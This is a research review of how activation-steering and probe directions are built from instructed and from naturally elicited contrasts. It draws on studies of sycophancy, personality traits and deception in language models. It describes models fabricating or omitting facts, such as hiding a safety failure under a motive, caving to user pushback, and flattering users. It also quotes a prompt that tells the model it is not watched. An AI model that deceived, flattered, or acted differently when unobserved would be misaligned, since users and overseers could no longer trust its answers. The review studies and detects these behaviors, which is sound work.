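# Instructed and naturally elicited contrasts for sycophancy, refusal and personality traits in language models

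## How instructed and natural contrasts are made

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviors include sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth), refusal (declining a request) and personality traits, which in this literature cover almost any manner of responding that fits an adjective, such as calm, impolite or dramatic. Researchers have found that many such behaviors correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of numbers that the model computes while it reads and writes. To find a direction, they usually record the model's internal activity in many cases where it shows the behavior and in many where it does not, then take the difference between the two averages.

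To make an instructed contrast, a researcher tells the model to flatter the user in one run and to be blunt in another, then compares the two. To make a natural contrast, the researcher asks the model questions without any instruction about flattery and sorts the answers by whether they flatter. Instructions are convenient because they produce the behavior on demand and in any quantity. But most people who want such a direction want it for uninstructed cases, such as a chatbot that gives in to an insistent user, and it is an open question how well a direction made from instructed cases carries over to them.

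### Directions, probes and steering

A language model's network is a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream and passes the result on. The value of that vector at one layer and position is called an activation, written h. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers. A model computes activations both for text it reads and for text it writes, so researchers can record them in either case.

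A difference in means turns two sets of activations into one direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula for a trait at a given layer, which in slightly simpler notation is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

Here x₊ runs over the n₊ responses that express the trait, x₋ runs over the n₋ responses that do not, and h(x) is the activation averaged over all the tokens of response x. What the two sets have in common cancels, so v contains every average difference between them, including differences that only accompany the trait.

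Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes toward the behavior and a negative one pushes away from it. Zeng and colleagues apply this rule at one layer and raise α in steps from 0 to 2.5. The rule uses v at its raw length, so a contrast with a bigger gap between its two averages gives a bigger push at the same α. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, first divide the direction by its length ‖v‖:

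h′ = h + α v/‖v‖

Now the strength setting alone determines the size of the push. Comparing an instructed direction with a natural one can give different results under these two rules, as the worked example below shows.

For detection, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation and estimates whether the behavior is present. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights also form a direction, but they are trained to separate the two classes, so this direction may differ from the difference in means, which joins the class averages. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) counts seven papers that compared ways of extracting a direction. Difference in means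 did best in six of them, and probe weights usually came second. The survey found no settled answer on which token positions to read.

Researchers commonly score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To measure transfer, they train a probe on one kind of data and score it on another.

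To compare two directions u and v they use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. With 8,192 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.01 in size. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore well above chance, but it still means that only a tenth of one direction's length lies along the other.

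### The instructed recipe

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied where a model's default persona sits among other characters it can play. As part of that study, they made directions for 240 traits in each of three open-weight models, following the persona-vector method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. The appendix to *The Assistant Axis* describes the steps.

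The recipe starts with opposing system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. For each trait, a frontier model wrote five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair instructing the model to show the trait and the other instructing it to show the opposite. In the example for "impolite", the positive prompt says that the model's responses "should be impolite or harsh", and the negative one instructs it to stay polite and respectful even when it gives its true opinion.

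The model then answers the same questions under both prompts. A good question gives the model a chance to show the trait without asking for it. For example, "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" should draw different answers from an acerbic model and a diplomatic one. The appendix gives a count of 2,400 responses per trait, which is what ten prompts and a shared list of 240 questions would yield.

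Some responses will ignore the instruction, so a judge (another language model prompted to score responses) rates each from 0, trait absent, to 100, trait strongly present, or marks it as a refusal. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten of its pairs showed a gap of 50 points or more. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which made an altruism direction in the small model Qwen 2.5-7B, kept a pair when the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one below 50. A pair scoring 51 and 49 would pass this test but fall far short of a 50-point gap. Requiring a large gap gives a cleaner contrast, but it favors responses in which the model exaggerates the trait.

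Finally, the researchers average the activations over all tokens in each response, then over all responses on each side, and subtract the negative average from the positive one.

Because both sides answer the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out. Both sides are also given instructions, so the effect of simply having an instruction cancels out too, but the difference between the instructions remains. The system prompt stays in the model's context while it writes and can influence every response token, so the average for "impolite" responses may reflect the instruction to be impolite, or the playing of a rude character, as well as the rudeness itself. The judge cannot filter this out because it receives only the text.

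### The natural recipe

To make a natural contrast, researchers write prompts that don't tell the model whether to show a behavior, collect its responses, and sort them by whether the behavior appears. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) did this for capitulation, where a model gives up a sound position after the user pushes back.

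GPT-5-mini wrote the openings of 3,000 conversations in which a user makes a false claim and an assistant corrects it, and another 3,000 in which a user states a strong opinion and the assistant stays neutral. Each opening was followed by one of ten stock phrases of pushback. The model under study, Gemma-3-12B-IT or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then wrote the next reply. The conversation contained no instruction to cave or hold firm. The reply is therefore the model's own, but the position it abandons or defends was written by GPT-5-mini.

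Labeling took more work than in the instructed recipe, where the prompt already gives a provisional label. GPT-5-mini cut each reply down to the part that showed whether it was sycophantic, and GPT-5 labeled the whole conversation as sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. A human annotator independently labeled 100 examples and agreed with GPT-5 on 88% of them. Baez and colleagues then trimmed the data until the two classes had the same average length and kept 500 examples of each. They recorded the activation at the token that ends the assistant's turn and took the difference between the two classes.

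The trimming is done because the two sides of a natural contrast can differ in many ways that have little to do with sycophancy. An instructed contrast has each question on both sides, whereas a given conversation in a natural contrast usually lands on only one. If the model gives in more often on nutrition than on arithmetic, for example, the sycophantic average includes more nutrition conversations, and the direction partly reflects that topic. Baez and colleagues list seven features that they tried to control, including topic, the wording of the pushback and the number of turns, but they still expect subtle differences to remain.

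Natural contrasts also depend on the model behaving both ways often enough. If it almost never shows the behavior unprompted, there are too few examples of it to average.

### Answers that the researcher supplies

A good deal of work on sycophancy uses data that are neither instructed nor natural. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set the pattern. They took multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the behavior. They attached the letter of that option to one copy of the question and the other letter to a second copy, and ran the model over both. The direction is the average difference between activations at the answer letter:

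v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(question, letter with the behavior) − h(question, letter without it)]

During generation they added a multiple of this vector at every position after the user's prompt.

This is a supplied-answer contrast. No prompt tells the model to be sycophantic. The model reads an answer that someone else filled in instead of choosing one itself, so the direction may reflect recognizing a sycophantic answer more than being about to give one.

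Panickssery and colleagues note that activations in this format always separate by whether the last token is an A or a B, so if one letter goes with the behavior more often than the other, some of that difference ends up in the vector. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) removes this confound by reordering the options so that both copies end in the same letter, with the user's favored answer as option A in one and the correct answer as option A in the other.

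Changing the prompt format can change the resulting direction substantially, even when the content stays the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions made from the same datasets with different prompt types had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

### A worked example

Suppose a direction is a sum of perpendicular parts, each of length 1. The trait part is t. The instruction part, i, is whatever else an instruction to show the trait adds to the activations. The topic part, c, represents the topics on which the model tends to show the trait without being told to. The instructed recipe gives t + i, because both sides of the contrast use the same questions and the topic part cancels. The natural recipe gives t + c, because it uses no instruction.

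The two directions overlap only in t, so their dot product is 1. Each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, even though both contain the whole trait. If the instruction part doubles while the trait part stays the same, the instructed direction becomes t + 2i, with length √5, and the cosine drops to 1/(√5 × √2), or about 0.32. A low cosine between the two sources could therefore mean that they picked up different versions of the trait, or just that one of them includes more that is unrelated to the trait.

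For steering, we want to know how much of the push goes along t. We assume both directions have length 1 before they are multiplied by α, as in the second steering rule. The table shows the push per unit of α.

| Direction | Cosine with natural direction | Push along trait, equal length | Push along extra part, equal length | Push along trait, raw length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: t + c | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 (topic) | 1 |
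| Instructed: t + i | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 (instruction) | 1 |
| Instructed: t + 2i | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.89 (instruction) | 1 |
| Instructed: 2t + i | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.45 (instruction) | 2 |
| Instructed: 2t + 2i | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 (instruction) | 2 |

In the basic case, the two directions move the trait equally far, even though their cosine is only 0.5. The natural direction also shifts the text toward certain topics, while the instructed direction shifts it toward whatever goes with obeying the instruction. When the instruction part is doubled, the instructed direction moves the trait less at the same α. A researcher would have to raise α by about 58% to restore the trait push to 0.71, and the push along i would then be twice the push along t.

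The last two rows show the effect of exaggeration. A model instructed to be rude is probably ruder than one that becomes rude without instruction, and a filter that requires a large score gap makes this more likely. If only the trait part doubles, the instructed direction steers about 26% more strongly than the natural one at equal length. If the instruction part also doubles, the direction doesn't change, and equal-length steering shows no advantage. Under the raw rule, the instructed direction looks twice as strong in both rows. So a report that instructed directions "steer better" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers used.

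Exaggeration also makes detection transfer better from natural to instructed data than the reverse. In the 2t + i row, if each case is scored by its projection onto a direction of length 1, the natural direction separates the averages of the two classes by 1.41 on both kinds of data, because the stronger trait in instructed data makes up for the missing topic. The instructed direction separates them by 2.24 on its own data but only 0.89 on natural data. If the scatter around the averages is similar everywhere, the natural direction detects the trait equally well on both kinds of data, while the instructed direction does worse on natural data, where the gap between the averages is 60% smaller.

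Xenos and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of whether a direction really picks up topic as well as the intended concept, though they did not compare instructed and natural contrasts. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and skewed the training examples so that about 90% came from one cluster of topics. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, which leaves at most 0.53 of its length for everything else, including the concept. Its steering score fell by 46% but recovered fully when they removed the topic component.

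Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the two sources directly in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, though for risk-taking only. In one task, the model flips cards for a reward at the risk of a loss. They made instructed directions from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", and natural ones by sorting card boards according to how many cards the model tended to flip. They then removed twelve "shortcut" directions for things like task wording, quantities and response format. The instructed directions kept 32% of their effect on behavior, and the natural ones kept 74%. Most of the instructed loss came from quantity cues. An instruction to flip many cards contains the idea of "many", so the resulting direction can raise the number of cards flipped without changing the model's attitude to risk. Much of the natural directions'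 effect also came from shortcuts in a second risk task, about pumping up balloons, where they kept only 7% of it. The instructed directions come from activations at the end of a prompt, not from responses written under instruction, so the percentages may not hold for persona vectors.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

The question of how instructed and natural contrasts compare comes from work on lying. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) ran the full comparison on one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scene, a fact and a user's question about that fact. In the instructed set, the system prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit information. In the spontaneous set, it gave the model a motive instead. In one such prompt, the model compiles a factory's safety logs after a guard failure has injured a worker,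 and reporting the failure will bring heavy fines. A judge labelled the spontaneous answers as honest or deceptive, while the instructed answers were labelled according to the instructions.

At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions on response tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. These values are close to the basic case of the worked example, though many other mixtures of parts would give the same values.

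Detection transferred better from spontaneous to instructed data than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest and on deceptive answers) of 0.980 on instructed lies, while the best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones. Part of this gap comes from the test sets, because instructed lies are easy to detect. A probe trained and tested on instructed lies scored 1.000, compared with 0.934 for one trained and tested on spontaneous lies. Relative to those scores, the transfers reached 98% and 96%, a small difference. The difference was much clearer when the probe had to identify the kind of lie. Probes trained on spontaneous lies still transferred well, but those trained on instructed lies caught only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, though they labelled nearly every honest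 answer correctly.

Instructed directions steered better than spontaneous ones in six of eight comparisons, across both kinds of prompt and both signs of α. The two exceptions were for omission on spontaneous prompts, the kind the spontaneous direction was built from. At a strength of 1, the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit and "loud" inside the model. But the study normalized its directions, and in the worked example a louder signal makes no difference at equal length unless the trait part grows relative to the rest. Instructed directions also do not always steer better. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions from the model's own choices moved risk-taking about seven times as far as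 directions from instructions, although they scaled the amount added to the spread of activations along each direction, so the lengths were not equal.

The directions that steered best in Luikham's study came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that position, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines at layer 35 of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, and a probe trained on spontaneous data did little better than guessing. Yet both kinds of direction could still make the model lie or stop it from lying. A single shared trait part does not easily explain this. If it made up the same share of both fabrication directions and they had nothing else in common, it would account for only about 23% of each one's length. There may be more than one way to push a model into the same behavior. The risk-taking experiments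 also suggest this, since instructed and own-choice directions kept about 92% of their effect on behavior after Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each whatever it shared with the other.

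## Experiments that change only the form of the prompt

When Luikham and Kocielnik and colleagues replaced an order with a motive or a free choice, they changed the content of the prompts as well as the source of the behavior. A tighter test keeps the questions fixed and changes only how the prompt elicits the behavior. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and Joschka Braun expanded it in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. It covers seven prompt types. The behavior doesn't arise unprompted in any of them, so the experiment is relevant to the difference between instructed and natural contrasts but doesn't test it directly. It can show how much a direction depends on the prompt format, and whether that matters for steering.

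### Seven prompt types

The two-option questions come from 36 public datasets, each of which tests one trait or attitude. These include narcissism, openness, conscientiousness and the desire for power, but not sycophancy or refusal. One question about short-sightedness offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and read all activations at layer 13 of 32. For every dataset and prompt type, Braun computed a difference in means from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

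The prompt types combine three components:

- An instruction. For narcissism, the positive version asks the model to respond as someone with a strong sense of self-importance, and the negative version asks for someone who values humility. Many of the instructions also spell out when to answer "Yes" and when to answer "No".
- Worked examples. Five questions come before the real one, with answers that show the behavior on the positive side and its opposite on the negative side.
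- A supplied answer. The prompt already contains the letter or word that shows the behavior, or the one that doesn't, as in the method of Panickssery and colleagues.

Three components allow eight combinations. Leaving out all three would make the two sides identical, so seven remain.

Braun read the activation at the answer token when the prompt supplied an answer, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks an answer. This is a weakness of the design, because a comparison between an instructed contrast and a plain supplied-answer contrast also compares two token positions.

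All seven directions faced the same test: plain questions with no instruction, examples or supplied answer. Braun added each direction once, at its raw length, and measured the change in

m = logit(answer with the behavior) − logit(answer without it)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Raising m by 1 multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the behavior by about 2.7.

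### Different directions with similar average effects

All seven prompt types raised m on average, and none was clearly best. On the six most steerable datasets, the average rise was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the type, which multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. On the six least steerable, some types lowered m. Braun and colleagues did not formally test the ranking of prompt types for statistical significance. They found that directions made from 5 to 30 random pairs vary too much to compare, while those made from 200 or more hardly vary.

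The directions were often far apart, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest values are between prompt types with a supplied answer and those without one. Braun suggests that token position is a likely reason, because choosing an answer requires different computations from continuing after one. Position can't be the only reason, though. Adding an instruction, examples or both to a prompt with a supplied answer doesn't change the position, yet the cosine with the plain supplied-answer direction fell as low as 0.25. Among the three types without a supplied answer, no cosine exceeded 0.44, even though two of them contain the same instruction and differ only in whether worked examples follow it.

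These directions steer about equally well despite being so different, possibly because they share a trait part and differ in the rest. At raw length, they would then push equally far along the trait, as in the earlier worked example. This explanation fits the finding that the types succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8.

Correlations across individual questions were much weaker, and the direction made from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. This fits less well with the idea that the directions work mainly through a shared trait component, since we'd then expect them to help on many of the same questions. The agreement across datasets could also arise because answers are easier to change in some datasets than in others. Steering with unrelated directions of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

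The test format may also have biased the comparison. Braun notes that it resembles the supplied-answer prompts and might favor directions made from them. But the model picks its test answer at the last token of the prompt, where activations were read for the prompt types without a supplied answer, and this could favor those types. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

### Questions steered the wrong way

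Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual questions, using supplied-answer directions for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect, and in several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions.

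The answer format caused part of the problem. The models were easier to steer toward the option labelled A in some datasets and toward B in others, and they were generally easier to steer toward "Yes" than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in their training data, but balancing doesn't make a model equally easy to steer toward each answer.

An instruction does not prevent this. In Braun's comparison, between 29% and 43% of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. A direction unrelated to the behavior would be expected to move about half of them the wrong way, so these figures are not impressive, although a small move in the wrong direction may not change the model's answer. The dataset mattered more than the prompt type, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

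### Why instructed directions settle quickly

The amount of data needed depends on the prompt type. Braun computed directions from small random subsets and compared each with the direction from the full data. With supplied answers, most datasets needed about 100 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.9. Ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets when the prompt had an instruction and no supplied answer.

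Within the supplied-answer type, Braun measured directional agreement, which is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final direction. Datasets with higher agreement were more steerable and had fewer questions that moved the wrong way, and their directions settled faster. These results might seem to favor the prompt type with the highest agreement, and to suggest that instructions give a cleaner view of the trait, but they come from comparing datasets within one prompt type.

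The trouble is that an instruction can create agreement by itself. Suppose the activation difference for pair k is m + eₖ, where m is the part common to all pairs and eₖ is scatter that averages to zero. Let σ² be the average squared length of the scatter. If the scatter is spread over many dimensions, the average of n pairs has a cosine with m of about

1 / √(1 + σ²/(n‖m‖²))

So a direction settles quickly when the common part is long compared with the scatter. The formula doesn't care what the common part contains.

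If the common part is a trait part t of length 1 and σ is 2, ten pairs give a cosine of about 0.85 with the final direction. Suppose that adding one fixed instruction to every positive prompt and another to every negative prompt adds the same shift of length 5, perpendicular to t, to each pair. The squared length of the common part rises from 1 to 26, and ten pairs now give a cosine of 0.99 with the final direction. The estimate therefore converges with fewer pairs, but it is a worse estimate of the trait, because the final direction now has a cosine of only about 0.20 with t rather than 1.

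These numbers are invented, but the mechanism fits the design, since Braun used one positive and one negative instruction for each dataset. Supplied answers also add scatter that has little to do with the trait. The answer with the behavior is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the difference between the letters points in opposite directions in different pairs. Instruction-only prompts avoid this because both prompts in a pair end in the same token.

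We can check whether consistency under an instruction is related to steerability using an appendix to the thesis, which gives an average cosine for each prompt type in each dataset as part of the analysis of how fast directions settle. The table below averages these cosines over the six most and six least steerable datasets.

| Prompt type | Activation read at | Six most steerable datasets | Six least steerable datasets |
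|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Last prompt token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Examples | Last prompt token | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Instruction and examples | Last prompt token | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Supplied answer | Answer token | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Supplied answer and instruction | Answer token | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Supplied answer and examples | Answer token | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All three | Answer token | 0.92 | 0.82 |

When prompts contain only a supplied answer, consistency drops from 0.89 in the most steerable group of datasets to 0.50 in the least steerable. With only an instruction, it stays at 0.99, even in datasets where steering barely works. Adding an instruction to a supplied answer raises consistency in the least steerable group from 0.50 to 0.83, but Braun found no matching gain in steering. The datasets were ranked using supplied-answer directions, which may make consistency look more closely tied to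 steerability for those prompts. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since effectiveness correlates across prompt types. I think instructed directions converge quickly mainly because the instruction is constant.

### Separation between positive and negative examples

A related idea is that a direction should steer better when the positive and negative examples are further apart. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, and impersonations of public figures. They built their directions from instructed contrasts, using a method modelled on persona vectors. For each behavior, they paired five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions and took the difference in mean activations at layer 15. They then steered the model's free-text answers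 and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each answer showed the behavior.

Separation did not predict success. Its correlation with the average trait score was −0.045, and it accounted for 0.2% of the variation between behaviors.

Several problems weaken this null result. Bas and Novak define separation in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between trait scores, and neither definition accounts for the scatter within each side. They also compared separation with the trait score after steering, not with the change that steering caused, so a direction that had no effect could still score well if the model already showed the behavior. As steering strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while the answers lost coherence. A longer direction reaches that decline at a lower strength setting, which could hide a benefit from separation.

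Their experiment on the amount of data fits the formula above. With more examples, the raw difference between the two sides shrank, but the model tolerated stronger steering. The squared length of an average over n pairs is about ‖m‖² + σ²/n. A direction from few examples is therefore longer partly because it contains more noise, so length alone is a poor sign of quality.

A measure that includes the scatter does better, at least for supplied answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio:

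SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

Here v is the difference in means. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, this ratio had correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability. The length of v may explain some of that correlation, because the steering used v at its raw length. But directional agreement, which ignores the length of v, had correlations almost as high, at 0.63 to 0.82. Braun's finding for supplied answers evidently extends beyond Llama 2.

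Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. But the unrelated features in that simulation were random noise that favored neither side of the contrast, whereas an instruction favors one side. In the numerical example above, the added shift would multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by 26 while cutting the cosine with the trait to 0.20. The ratio is useful for comparing behaviors under one prompt format, but much less useful for choosing between an instructed contrast and another kind.

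Finding a concept in the activations also doesn't guarantee being able to steer with it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied simple facts with one-token answers. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover many of the answers, but adding a difference in means there had no effect. Steering worked in later layers, where applying the model's own output layer to the activations already gave the answer. Across 24 two-answer concepts and five models, how well this decoding worked had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect. One-token facts are very different from personality traits, so this particular measure may not work for traits.

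Separately made directions can also agree even when steering with them has no effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found a direction shared across different prompt cues only in the model whose behavior steering changed. But in Qwen-3.5 9B, where steering had no effect, directions made with a single cue on different datasets still had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64. In Braun's comparison of prompt types, by contrast, directions with low cosines all had some effect. Comparisons of instructed and natural contrasts therefore need both cosines and a steering test on the same uninstructed cases.

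### When an instruction cancels but still changes the direction

In the contrasts discussed so far, the instruction contaminates the result because it differs between the two sides. Tan and colleagues put the same sentence on both sides of a supplied-answer contrast, so its effect should cancel. They placed the sentence, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans", either as the system prompt or before the question. They made directions under several such prompts, including ones that discouraged the behavior, and scaled them to the same length before testing them under other prompts.

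The directions still changed. Two prompts gave more similar directions when the model's unsteered answers under them were more similar. The rank correlation between the difference in behavior under two prompts and the cosine similarity of their directions was −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. Steering also transferred better between prompts under which the model behaved similarly, but this correlation was weaker (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen).

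An instruction may therefore affect a direction in two ways. It can add its own content to the difference, and it can change the model's state, which changes the difference that the same answers produce. Removing the instruction's content from a persona vector would correct only for the added content. The change of state matters most when the instruction moves the model far from its usual behavior, as an order to be rude or narcissistic probably does in a model trained to be polite. Tan and colleagues point out that people often want to steer a model toward behavior it does not normally show, and that directions tend to carry over least well in those cases.

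## Sycophancy directions from the model's own responses

Natural contrasts may avoid these problems with instructions, but sycophancy covers several behaviors, and two directions for it can be nearly perpendicular even when neither involves an order to agree or flatter. Most of the studies below compare two uninstructed contrasts, so they show how far apart such directions can be but don't test the effect of an instruction.

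### Giving in on facts and on opinions

Baez and colleagues made their two sets of pushback conversations to test whether a model represents giving in on a fact the same way as giving in on an opinion. They trained probes and computed a difference in means on each set, then tested the probes and the differences in means on both sets. The table shows the probes' AUROC and the largest percentage-point change in the rate of sycophantic replies across steering strengths.

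| Model | Tested on | Probe from same set | Probe from other set | Steering, direction from same set | Steering, direction from other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the factual and opinion directions steer about equally well on both sets. In Llama, using the direction from the other set cuts the effect by half for facts and by two thirds for opinions. This fits the cosine between the two directions, which is 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Yet all the directions come from the models' own replies, with the same pushback phrases, labeling model and token position.

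The cosines are from only one layer per model, layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. Baez and colleagues chose these layers because steering worked best there. The cosines might differ at other layers.

The high cosine in Gemma may also be partly due to wording. As a control, Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on only the words of the replies. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual replies and 0.91 on its opinion replies, almost as high as the probes. In their examples, Gemma gives in on a fact with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on an opinion with "You're right to push back." If Gemma uses similar apologies in both settings, the two directions will align partly because both reflect that shared wording. The classifier was less accurate on Llama's replies, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.84.

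Treating the two kinds of capitulation separately helped modestly in practice. In Llama, steering with one combined direction reduced sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions at best. Adding the two directions separately, each with its own strength, reduced it to 9% and 7%. Having two strengths to tune instead of one should itself produce some gain.

### Agreement, false agreement and praise

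In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim although it can give the right answer, from genuine agreement, where the claim is true, and from sycophantic praise, such as calling the user brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that praise and agreement can each occur without the other.

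Their main data consist of simple arithmetic and factual statements. In one example, a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 asks what the model believes, and the model replies that it thinks the answer is 5. To make sure that the model could answer correctly, they kept only questions that it got right in at least 80% of 50 samples when asked neutrally. They added praise to some replies and introduced the user as a professor, so that praise for simple arithmetic would clearly be excessive.

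These replies are templates, and the unsteered model gave sycophantic answers to such questions almost 0% of the time. The main experiment is therefore a supplied-answer contrast, in which the model is given false agreement that it would almost never have generated itself.

In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, reached a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Four other models showed the same general pattern.

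Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. Two more ordinary features could produce the same geometry, though. Suppose that agreeing adds a vector a to the activation, that giving a false answer adds a perpendicular vector f, and that the data contain equal numbers of all four combinations: true agreement, false agreement, true disagreement and false disagreement. The difference in means between false agreement and everything else then points along a + f, and the one for true agreement points along a − f. Their cosine is

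cos = (‖a‖² − ‖f‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖f‖²)

At a cosine of 0.99, f is only about 7% as long as a, and at a cosine of 0.07, it is about 93% as long. So the directions would separate in the middle layers, even without a feature specific to sycophancy, if the model first represented that the reply agrees with the user and only later that it is false.

The steering results don't rule out the simple account either. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and changed genuine agreement and praise by at most about 1 point. But when a and f are equally long, steering along a + f has no component along a − f, so the simple account also predicts selective steering. Genuine agreement could not have risen much, because the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim.

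The result for praise is harder to dismiss because agreement and praise varied independently in the data. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering toward praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points on average and the rate of the most affected kind of agreement by 7.9 points, so the separation is good but incomplete.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also made directions from labeled replies in SYCON-Bench, where a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. This contrast is much closer to a natural one. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give way 0.26 turns earlier on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. The two directions had similar effects on the number of times the model reversed its position (0.14 and 0.10), so their separation is less clear in these conversations than in the templates.

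### Asking about both sides

People who steer a model away from sycophancy usually still want it to agree with users who are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested for this by presenting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. A model that agrees with one user that cats make better pets and with another that dogs do is probably following the user. If it agrees that the Earth is round but denies that it is flat, its agreement is justified.

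Buchan asked each question 20 times with some randomness and computed a direction from agreeing to disagreeing at layer 8, just before the reply. On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Steering cut agreement on these topics by 89%, from an average of 93%. On established facts where the model agreed with the true side 96% of the time before steering, steering cut agreement by 14%. Across all six factual topics, including one where the model was less sure, the drop was 20%.

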